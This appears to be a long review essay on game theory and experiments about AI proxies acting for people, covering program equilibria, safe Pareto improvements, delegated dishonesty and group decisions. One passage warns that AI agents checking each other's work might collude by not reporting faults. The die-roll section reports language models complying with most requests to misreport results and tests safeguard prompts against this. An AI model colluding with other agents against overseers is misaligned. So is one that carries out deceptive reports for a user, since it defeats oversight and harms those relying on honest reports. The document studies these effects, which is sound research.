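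Proofs are poorly suited to language models, however, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Simulating the other program is more practical, but two programs that each start by simulating the other will never finish. A method that Oesterheld published in 2019 avoids this problem. With a probability of, say, 10 per cent, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, they run nine nested simulations on average before one cooperates without simulating, and each program in the chain then copies that cooperation. Against this program, always defecting earns an average of 1.4, compared with 3 for cooperating.

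This method can fail with three players. If each program simulates two others 90 per cent of the time, every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one opponent at random isn't always enough either. A program that finds its opponent defecting may not be able to determine whether that opponent defected first or is punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then reach almost all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's result allows. They also prove that simulation cannot reach the full range of outcomes without shared random numbers.

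### What a counterparty can check

All these results assume that each side sees the other's actual program. Duclaux and colleagues also study players who see only part of it. They prove that if each player could substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but acts however the player likes, the possible outcomes (leaving aside randomised strategies) would be exactly the equilibria of the original game, which in the postal trade means mutual defection. Testing a proxy in advance does not help if the proxy can tell the test from the real exchange.

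Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with small collections of programs suggest that partial visibility can still help, since programs that could learn more about each other could generally sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. With full visibility, every population they tried with eight kinds of program ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of those with ten kinds. These figures depend on which programs they included, and the results for two of the pairings among the eight depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be.

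Duclaux and colleagues worry about some of this cooperation. When developers have AI agents check one another's work, the agents may cooperate by agreeing not to report a fault. Keeping such agents from learning much about each other would then be a safety measure, though it would be an obstacle for two people trading by post.

### Making a conflict harmless

Programs can guarantee cooperation in the postal trade, but they don't settle the price of a bicycle, because the buyer and seller would each like to commit to a different price. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose a way to limit the damage from such conflicts without first agreeing on what is fair. The principals change their proxies' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the proxies would have played the original game.

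In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
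| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives will arm. That leaves them to choose between demanding and refraining. If both demand, they go to war, and each gets a payoff of −3.

The two parliaments can agree to give their representatives different instructions. First, the representatives may choose only unarmed options. Second, they must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. The representatives now face exactly the same four pairs of numbers as in the armed game, so they have the same reasons to demand or refrain. The countries' actual payoffs, however, are these:

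| Who demands the desert | Under the original instructions | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country can lose by the change, and neither has to predict what the representatives will do. If the representatives would play the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time. The chance of war would be 1 in 16, and each country's expected payoff would be 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions.

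The false value for a clash is essential. If the representatives knew that a clash was worth 1 to their own country, demanding would always be better than refraining, so they would always clash. Aliceland might object to this if it expected Bobbesia to back down under the original instructions, because it would get 1 from the clash instead of the 2 it expected.

The instructions must also depend on each other, because a country that disarmed unconditionally would lose 5 if the other kept its army. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each parliament submit a program that plays the new game if the other parliament's program is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. They prove that such programs can carry out every safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium, as long as each player would get at least the minimum they could secure under the original instructions.

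### What the proxies have to be like

The argument makes two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if the first becomes the second when the actions are renamed and each player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number and increased or decreased by a constant.

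Both assumptions can fail. A representative who could make further commitments might threaten to use an action that otherwise makes no sense. Names can also matter, since people often coordinate on whatever stands out. A language model that was cautious when the word "war" appeared but reckless when the same numbers described a quarrel would violate the second assumption. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include such context, which is reasonable in theory but makes it harder to find two games that match.

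Sometimes only one side needs to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots choose which of two projects to work on while sharing a resource. The first robot can steal from the resource, and the second can guard it, which slows both of them down. The first robot's owner is always better off if it steals, so the second robot guards. The first robot's owner can do better by visibly forbidding it to steal and telling it to value each choice of projects as if stealing and guarding were still going on. The second robot then has no reason to guard. The payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 if both robots would have chosen the first project, and from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 if both would have chosen the second. The owners also do better in the two cases where the robots choose different projects.

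Finding such improvements in a large game can take an impractical amount of computation. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they extend the idea to an outsider who chooses which game other people will play. They show that, given a list of games and assumptions like the two above, simple rules of inference can efficiently find every comparison that follows.

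### Side payments, burned money and bets

Later work gives the principals more ways to change the game. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider commitments that others can verify only afterwards, which are easier to arrange than a proxy whose instructions everyone can read in advance. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players first play a "token game", whose moves are only symbols, and commit to act and pay each other according to its result.

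Their example is a version of Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The second player also has a third option, to concede, which always gives that player 0 and the first player 8. Nobody would choose it voluntarily, but together with side payments it can improve the other outcomes:

| Moves in the token game | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
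|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with a chance of 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and receives 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and receives 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game keeps its structure and no outcome gets worse for anyone. To preserve that structure, the players have to keep some risk of a crash. Without that risk, daring would become more attractive and they could no longer expect the same choices as before.

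Destroying money can serve the same purpose. In some games, any change that makes an outcome better for one player makes it so good for the other that their incentives change. The other player can then agree to destroy the excess. The players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game. With that option, an improvement is possible in almost any game where the players' total gain can vary.

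In tests on randomly generated games, these methods made improvements possible more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Side payments helped the most. Like the earlier simulations of random delegation games, these tests don't show how often suitable opportunities occur in real negotiations.

### Why people might still refuse

An agreement that makes conflict harmless can still leave someone worse off, because people who know about it may behave differently before any conflict starts. Suppose the buyer and seller of the bicycle agree that if their proxies deadlock, the sale will go ahead at 80. If each still committed to a hard limit half the time, their average gains would rise from 15 to 20. But a hard limit now carries no risk. A buyer with a limit of 70 pays 70 or 80, while a flexible buyer pays 80 or 90, so every buyer will set a hard limit. Every seller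 will set one too, and the price will always be 80. A seller who had expected to get 90 because the buyer would give way would be right to refuse the agreement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests requiring each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. This protects people who agree to the improvement, but only if they can check what the other side's proxy would have demanded had they refused. The suggestion also doesn't settle how the other side will treat people who refuse, or which improvement to choose when there are several.

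*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses these problems with programs that can renegotiate. Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, while slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and without a meeting both get 0. If each person expects the other to give way, each person's program insists on the slot that person prefers, and the meeting doesn't happen.

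A renegotiating program first works out what its default program and the other person's would do. If the defaults would fail to agree and both renegotiating programs accept the same better outcome, they switch to it. Otherwise, they keep to their defaults. Two people with such programs could agree to fall back on slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that people who care only about their own expected gain never do worse by submitting some program of this kind, as long as they are sure nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

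They also partly answer which improvement to choose. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each person can safely accept any outcome that gives the other no more than the other would get from their own worst efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that amount is 1, which the other person would get by surrendering completely. Accepting slot 3 as a fallback therefore gives the other no reason to hold out for more. If both people reason this way, each is certain to get at least 1.

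These guarantees depend on the assumption about punishment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers work, now says that their main algorithm needs revising because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages others to exploit it. The Center also plans to test whether current models understand such proposals at all. So far, the case for safe Pareto improvements rests on proofs and small examples, and nobody has shown that people or language models would accept these improvements when the stakes are real.

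### An AI that can only cooperate

Much simpler commitments are closer to existing products. A developer could build a proxy that never cheats and let everyone see which proxy a person uses. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people's choice between such a "moral AI" and an unconstrained one. "Moral" here means only that the AI cannot defect.

The model has two kinds of people, and nobody can tell them apart. Selfish people care only about their material payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit, *b*, when both sides cooperate. Ao and Wu use the payoffs from the postal trade above: 5 for defecting against a cooperator (*T*), 3 for mutual cooperation (*R*), 1 for mutual defection (*P*) and 0 for cooperating with a defector (*S*). With *b* = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator.

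The cooperation threshold is the lowest chance of meeting a cooperator at which a conditional cooperator is willing to cooperate. If that chance is *p*, cooperating is worth 6*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is at least as good when *p* is 1/2 or more. In general,

cooperation threshold = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*)

Suppose only 30 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Even if all of them cooperated, the chance of meeting one would be below 1/2. So without the moral AI, everyone defects and gets 1, even conditional cooperators who meet each other.

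A conditional cooperator who uses a visible moral AI no longer has this problem. Another conditional cooperator will see that it is safe to cooperate and will do so. If nobody else uses the moral AI, its first user gets 6 with a probability equal to the share of conditional cooperators, and otherwise 0. The alternative is a certain 1, so the moral AI is worth using when that share is above 1/6:

adoption cutoff = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*)

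Not every conditional cooperator will adopt the moral AI, because those with an unconstrained AI can cooperate when they meet a moral AI and still protect themselves against everyone else. As more people adopt the moral AI, fewer of the remaining unconstrained users are cooperators, which makes adopting it less attractive. Selfish people never adopt it in this version of the model, because they prefer to defect against those who do.

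The material payoffs, which leave out the additional benefit *b*, are as follows:

| Share of conditional cooperators | How many of them use the moral AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 30 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, both they and selfish people earn more on average than the payoff of 1 they would get without the moral AI, but selfish people gain far more. Ao and Wu then assume that the kind of person with the higher material payoff becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators and demand for the moral AI therefore both fall until the share reaches 1/6 and nobody uses the moral AI. Without the AI, the share would have stayed at 30 per cent, because everyone would have earned the same.

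This decline depends on the assumption that preferences spread according to material success. Ao and Wu offer no data on whether that happens, or whether it takes years or generations. Their moral AI is also unusually easy to exploit because it cooperates with everyone. A proxy like DupocBot, which first checks what the other side will do, wouldn't expose its user in this way.

Ao and Wu consider three changes to the model. In the first, people don't always see which AI the other side is using. This is realistic. The Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard for communication between agents, requires an agent to publish a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave. If each person sees the other's AI only 80 per cent of the time, the moral AI is less useful as a commitment, and people stop using it when the share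 of conditional cooperators falls to 20.8 per cent, so the decline ends earlier.

The opposite happens if the restriction sometimes fails. Suppose the user of a moral AI can defect after all in 10 per cent of cases, and everyone knows this but can't tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators still benefit from cooperating with a moral AI, and its users can sometimes take advantage of them by defecting. The moral AI therefore remains attractive for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls to 15.5 per cent.

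Finally, people might be able to refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone then uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone gets 3, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling. But there are other equilibria. If refusing leaves each side with 0.5, for example, selfish people still do better in some of them, including some where conditional cooperators make up as little as 8.3 per cent of the population.

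## How people behave when a machine acts for them or faces them

In experiments, people ask machines for things they wouldn't do themselves, and they treat a person less well when a machine makes that person's decisions. These findings give reasons to doubt the assumption, made in most of the earlier models, that people know what they want before they instruct anybody and that choosing whether to act or delegate doesn't change it. Ao and Wu's model likewise assumes that a selfish person stays selfish whichever AI they use.

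### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watch a die roll, report the number and receive that many cents. They can report a 6 every time, whatever they saw. Everyone in the study saw the same ten rolls, for which honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting all 6s earned 60.

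The first study assigned 597 people in the United States to one of four conditions. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others wrote rules stating which number a program should report for each of the six possible rolls. A third group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always 6. The rest set the program's goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people faced the same conditions, but those with access to a program could still report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever interface they had.

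| | Honest participants | People in study 1 | People in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting oneself | 95% | 152 | 205 |
| Writing rules | about 75% | 142 | 104 |
| Choosing examples | about 50% | 150 | 103 |
| Setting a goal | about 15% | 153 | 99 |

The numbers for study 2 exclude people who had a program but chose not to use it. Honesty rates in the two studies were almost the same.

The dial explains part of the lowest figure, because Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose the extreme position for accuracy. Someone who turned the dial at random would be counted as honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent of the time. Random turning would also put 14 per cent at the opposite extreme, but at least a quarter of participants chose it, judging by the figures in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase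 dishonest behavior*. The differences between conditions also remained when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of these categories.

### Rules, goals and responsibility

Writing rules is close to direct instruction. Like the strategy σ in the bicycle sale, the six rules cover every case, so the program has nothing left to decide. A person who wants 6 cents for a roll of 3 has to write "if 3, report 6".

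Setting the dial is closer to delegation, because the person sends a short instruction *m* and the program's rule π determines the reports. Here π turned the dial's position into a target between 35 and 60, then changed individual rolls until the reports added up to that target, without the participant specifying any false report.

The rule "always report 6" and the dial setting "maximize profit" both earn 60 cents, yet people cheated far more readily with the dial. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or having others see them that way, and a vague goal makes it easier to cheat without this happening. Suppose someone would give up 40 cents to avoid writing down a lie, but only 10 cents to avoid turning a dial towards profit. Cheating fully earns 25 cents more than honest reporting, so this person would write honest rules but set the dial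 to profit.

People who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves, a difference Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Vagueness can't explain it. Perhaps writing one false rule in advance feels less like lying than making a series of false reports.

Rules make responsibility easy to trace because they show who decided to lie. With the dial, users can say that they asked for profit and never for false reports, and the developer can say that the program did what its users wanted. In the die-roll task, there is no honest way to increase profit, so users who turned the dial away from accuracy cannot plausibly claim that the false reports surprised them. A landlord who tells a pricing program to maximise profit could more plausibly claim surprise if the program broke the law, since most ways of raising profit are legal. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing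 program that fixed prices unlawfully, although it was marketed only as pursuing every opportunity to raise the price.

They recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always letting people choose not to delegate. In two later studies, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

### Asking a person or a machine to cheat

Instructions to a language model can be as precise as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions both for a human agent and for a language model. They judged that 25 per cent of these instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules, so the 85 per cent figure for the dial doesn't apply to chatbots. Independent raters thought 40 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, so some people may have judged their own instructions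 leniently.

People did not ask the machine for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human agent, but the machine complied much more often. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as agents and paid them a bonus for following instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 42 per cent of the human agents complied when told to cheat fully, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. In this task, people did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines: on average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent 85.0 per cent.

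Asking an agent to cheat is more profitable when the agent is more likely to obey. If an agent who refuses to cheat reports the die rolls honestly, asking for full cheating brings in an extra 10.5 cents on average from a human agent (42 per cent of 25) and about 23 cents from GPT-4. Someone who would give up 15 cents to avoid asking should therefore ask only the machine. Participants asked both for about the same, perhaps because they didn't know how obedient the machine would be. In an additional study, people could see agents' past reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

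Köbis and colleagues also tested safeguards on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without safeguards, Llama complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and the other three models with 98 per cent. They then added one of three messages: a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The message appeared either in the developer's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

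GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whatever the message said and wherever it was placed. The three newer models still complied with requests to cheat most of the time, except when the flat ban came at the end of the user's request. The models were more cautious in the tax task, where any of the messages worked fairly well at the end of the request for every model except Llama. A flat ban is hard to use widely because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. All four models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

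### Who gets the blame

A person might also delegate so that others will blame them less. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whose answers would determine another person's bonus: their own, or those of an agent. For about half of the participants, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was a program that made as many errors as the participants did. The people whose bonuses were at stake could then add up to 4 euros to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to 4 euros. Their average responses, in euros, were:

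| | Own work | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Success, human agent available | +2.03 | +2.09 |
| Success, program available | +2.38 | +2.70 |
| Failure, human agent available | +0.73 | +0.83 |
| Failure, program available | +0.85 | +1.30 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the program received 0.44 more than people who had relied on their own work, a significant difference (p = 0.041). For people who had delegated to a human, the difference was 0.10 and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

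The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in another do not show that the groups differ. People who delegated to the program also received 0.32 more after a success, when there was no blame to shift. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that some evaluators may have liked the decision to use a program. Participants did not take much advantage of this leniency either, as 56 per cent delegated to the program and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who thought they had made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate.

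### Groups that must reach a target

Delegation can also make people more generous. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six people start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, each person gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses it.

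If all six give 2 in every round, each keeps 20. Somebody who gives nothing keeps 40 if the other five make up the difference, but can expect only 4 if the group fails. Each person is therefore tempted to let the others pay, but the group may fail if several people do so.

The experiment compared four kinds of group. In the first, people played for themselves. In the second, each person chose one of five ready-made agents: three always gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), one gave only when the others had given little, and one gave only when the others had given enough. In the third, participants programmed the agents by setting a first contribution, a threshold, and the responses to contributions above, at and below it. The fourth combined three people with three agents taken from programmed groups that had succeeded. Nobody could change an agent during the game.

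| | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Programmed agents | 8 | 87.5% |
| People and agents | 16 | 68.8% |

These samples are small. In total, 20 of the 23 groups of agents succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment.

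Participants' choices are more informative than the groups' success rates. Participants more often picked agents that always gave 4, and less often picked agents that always gave nothing, than a model fitted to people's own play predicted. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the experiments, reports that most participants said they had wanted the group to succeed more than they had wanted to gain personally.

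Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment that prevents people from stopping their own contributions in anger after they see somebody else give nothing. Unlike the visible commitments in the previous section, it need not influence the other side. The benefit may have little to do with machines. The same researchers cite bargaining experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which people were fairer when they programmed an agent, but just as fair when they wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation.

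A larger experiment by the same group, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found a serious drawback. The researchers put 460 people into groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50 per cent risk of losing everything if the group missed it. At that risk, a player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps 20 on average, the same as one who gives a fair share in a group that succeeds. Some participants played for themselves, and others programmed a delegate that responded to the average contribution of the rest of the group. Halfway through, the researchers announced a second game, for which people could reprogram their delegates.

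Delegates contributed something in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But when players could give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, only about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves. When the choices were limited to 0, 2 and 4, delegating groups put more into the fund, averaging 91.8 in the first game, but didn't succeed significantly more often.

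People who play for themselves can see in the last rounds how much is missing and contribute exactly that, whereas delegates tend to overshoot or undershoot the target. If a group's total is as likely to be below the target of 80 as above it, the group fails half the time, however cooperative its members are. Terrucha and colleagues did find that people whose delegates had failed raised their contributions in the second game, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to contribute less than successful ones, though only seven groups had failed that way.

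People also disliked delegating, even when it worked. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, most said they would rather play for themselves next time, though fewer said so if they had programmed their own agent. Delegation made payoffs more unequal. People in mixed groups gave the agents little credit. Twelve of the 15 people whose mixed groups failed thought the humans had given more, although the agents had given very slightly more.

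### Facing somebody else's AI

These beliefs matter to anyone who sends a proxy to deal with a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games. In some rounds, ChatGPT made the other participant's decision, but that participant still received the payoff. The study used the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is very old by current standards.

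In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other part of 10 units, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. In the trust game, a sender can pass on 2 units, which the researchers triple, and the receiver decides how much of the 6 to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 8 and the other gets 1. In the stag hunt, the players get 8 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. In the coordination game, both players name one of five planets and get 5 each if they match, or 2 each if they don't.

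| | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Senders who trust the receiver | 74% | 62% |
| Average amount the receiver returns | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperation in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Players naming the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

Letting people personalise ChatGPT's decisions through seven questions, such as "selfishness or altruism", did not change how others responded to it. People who had used ChatGPT before responded much like those who hadn't.

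In their preprint *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) estimated that these reactions reduced average payoffs by 6 per cent, with reductions ranging from about 3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 per cent in the ultimatum game. They calculated this by pairing people who each behaved as though they faced an AI, so the estimate leaves out the AI's own choices. When they included ChatGPT's choices in the published version, average payoffs rose in the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but fell in the coordination game, where ChatGPT rarely named the popular planet.

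In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated. If its counterparty cooperates 49 per cent of the time, the counterparty earns 6.53 on average and the person ChatGPT represents earns 2.96. Two people who each cooperate 56 per cent of the time earn 4.37 each. Using ChatGPT raises the combined earnings from 8.73 to 9.49, but the counterparty benefits while the user earns 1.41 less. Most of this loss occurs because ChatGPT always cooperates. Even if the counterparty had cooperated 56 per cent of the time, as people do with each other, the user would have earned only 3.24.

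The adverse reaction disappeared when people could delegate secretly. Participants who didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as if they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate. Participants delegated 41 per cent of decisions when delegation was hidden and 38 per cent when it was visible. Both figures may overstate how often people would delegate in ordinary life, because participants who delegated didn't have to write a justification for their choice. Another 647 people tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, and did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma. Written justifications, however, made ChatGPT identifiable in every game except the coordination game.

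Dvorak and colleagues point out that disclosure rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, could therefore have a drawback. Secrecy isn't a good remedy, though, because the person on the other side can't decide how to respond to an AI they don't know about. Participants also played each game without learning the results, so they never found out how cooperative ChatGPT was.

Nobody appears to have repeated all five games with a newer model, but related experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on what they know about an AI's aims. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studied markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, where customers can't tell what they need and rely on an expert. According to the summary in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), customers trusted language-model experts less than human ones when they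 couldn't see what the model was supposed to maximise. When they could see it, well-meaning experts who delegated to a model could win customers from selfish ones. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* also cites prisoner's dilemma experiments from 2024 in which people could talk to a language model before playing. Cooperation was high if the model was prompted to care about fairness.

### What a model would have to change

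For the die-roll results, a model has to let a person's payoff depend on the instruction as well as the outcome. In Kolumbus and Nisan's meta-game, two instructions that lead to the same actions are equally good. A person who minds writing "report 6" more than setting a dial to profit does not fit that assumption. One remedy is to subtract a moral cost that depends on the instruction:

payoff = money − *c*(*m*)

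The cost *c* is high for an explicit lie and low for a vague goal that leads to a lie. If blame depends on who acted, the payoff also needs a term for expected punishment, but its size is hard to estimate from Feier and colleagues' evidence.

People's reactions to another person's AI involve both beliefs and preferences, and two of Dvorak's games help to separate them. In the stag hunt, people who care only about their own money should cooperate if they think the other side will cooperate more than half the time. Doubting that ChatGPT will cooperate is therefore enough to reduce cooperation, although these doubts were mistaken, because ChatGPT always cooperated. In the trust game, the receiver has nothing to predict, because the sender has already sent the money, and whatever the receiver returns goes to a person. Receivers still returned 8 per cent less when ChatGPT had made the sender's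 decision, so they must have felt less grateful or cared less about the person it acted for.

Other experiments also suggest a change in preferences. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people expected machines to be as cooperative as humans and exploited them anyway. These people may be applying a different norm to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) investigates this by asking participants how appropriate it is for a person, or a language model acting for one, to divide money in various ways or to reject an offer. If people avoid unfairness because it breaks a norm, a formal model could keep their aversion to breaking norms the same and change only the norm that applies to machines.

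When delegation is hidden, standard theory predicts that people who think they may be facing an AI will respond with a weighted average of how they treat people and how they treat AIs. On Dvorak and colleagues' index of behaviour that raises payoffs, people scored 0.69 towards humans and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. Because 41 per cent of decisions were delegated, the predicted score was 0.67. People actually scored 0.71 when delegation was hidden, so a model in which they ignore the possibility of an AI until somebody tells them about it would fit better.

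A model of delegation in the collective-risk games should account for two opposing effects. Delegation removes the temptation to retaliate, which a person can feel in round five but not when programming a delegate beforehand. It also introduces the errors people make when they program a delegate for situations they haven't seen. Removing the temptation may have mattered more in the game with six players, a 90 per cent risk and three possible contributions, but the programming errors clearly mattered more in the game with four players, a 50 per cent risk and five possible contributions.

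## Group decisions: one shared assistant or one proxy for each person

In the collective-risk games, each person or delegate controlled a separate contribution. But some groups, such as housemates with one thermostat or friends planning a holiday together, need a single decision that applies to everyone. They could all instruct the same AI and let it choose, or each could send a proxy to take part in a discussion, vote or auction.

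### One assistant for several people

An assistance game with one person is fully cooperative, because the person and the assistant want the same thing. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to several people. Each person *i* has a private reward function *R*ᵢ, which the assistant doesn't know at the start. The assistant tries to maximise some combination of everyone's rewards, usually the sum:

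*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ

Each person, however, cares only about their own *R*ᵢ, and so may gain by giving the assistant a false impression.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an assistant that will book their holiday. A beach holiday is worth 0.6 to Ana, the mountains 0.4 and a city 0. The assistant asks for everyone's first choice, books the most popular one and breaks ties at random. Ben names the mountains and Carla names the city. If Ana honestly names the beach, each option has a one-in-three chance of being booked, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she names the mountains instead, the mountains win and she gets 0.4.

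A better rule would not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a procedure without randomness has at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences, then either one person dictates the outcome or somebody's best move sometimes depends on what the others do. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance. Ana, Ben and Carla could draw a name from a hat and book that person's favourite, which gives nobody a reason to lie. But the draw never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and a second person values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but cannot be chosen.

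Similar incentives arise when an assistant learns from what people do. In a second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a common family of learning methods that match the average of everyone's demonstrations. A thermostat that averages two requests is a simple analogue. If Alice wants 23 degrees and Bob wants 21, honest requests produce 22. Alice can get 23 by asking for 25, but Bob can then bring the room back to 21 by asking for 17. If the dial runs from 15 to 30, they keep adjusting until Alice asks for 30 and Bob asks for 15, which sets the room to 22.5 degrees.

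With a third housemate, the thermostat could use the middle request instead of the average, so nobody would gain by exaggerating. This works because temperatures lie on a line and each person likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Holidays and most of the tasks people would give an assistant have no such natural order.

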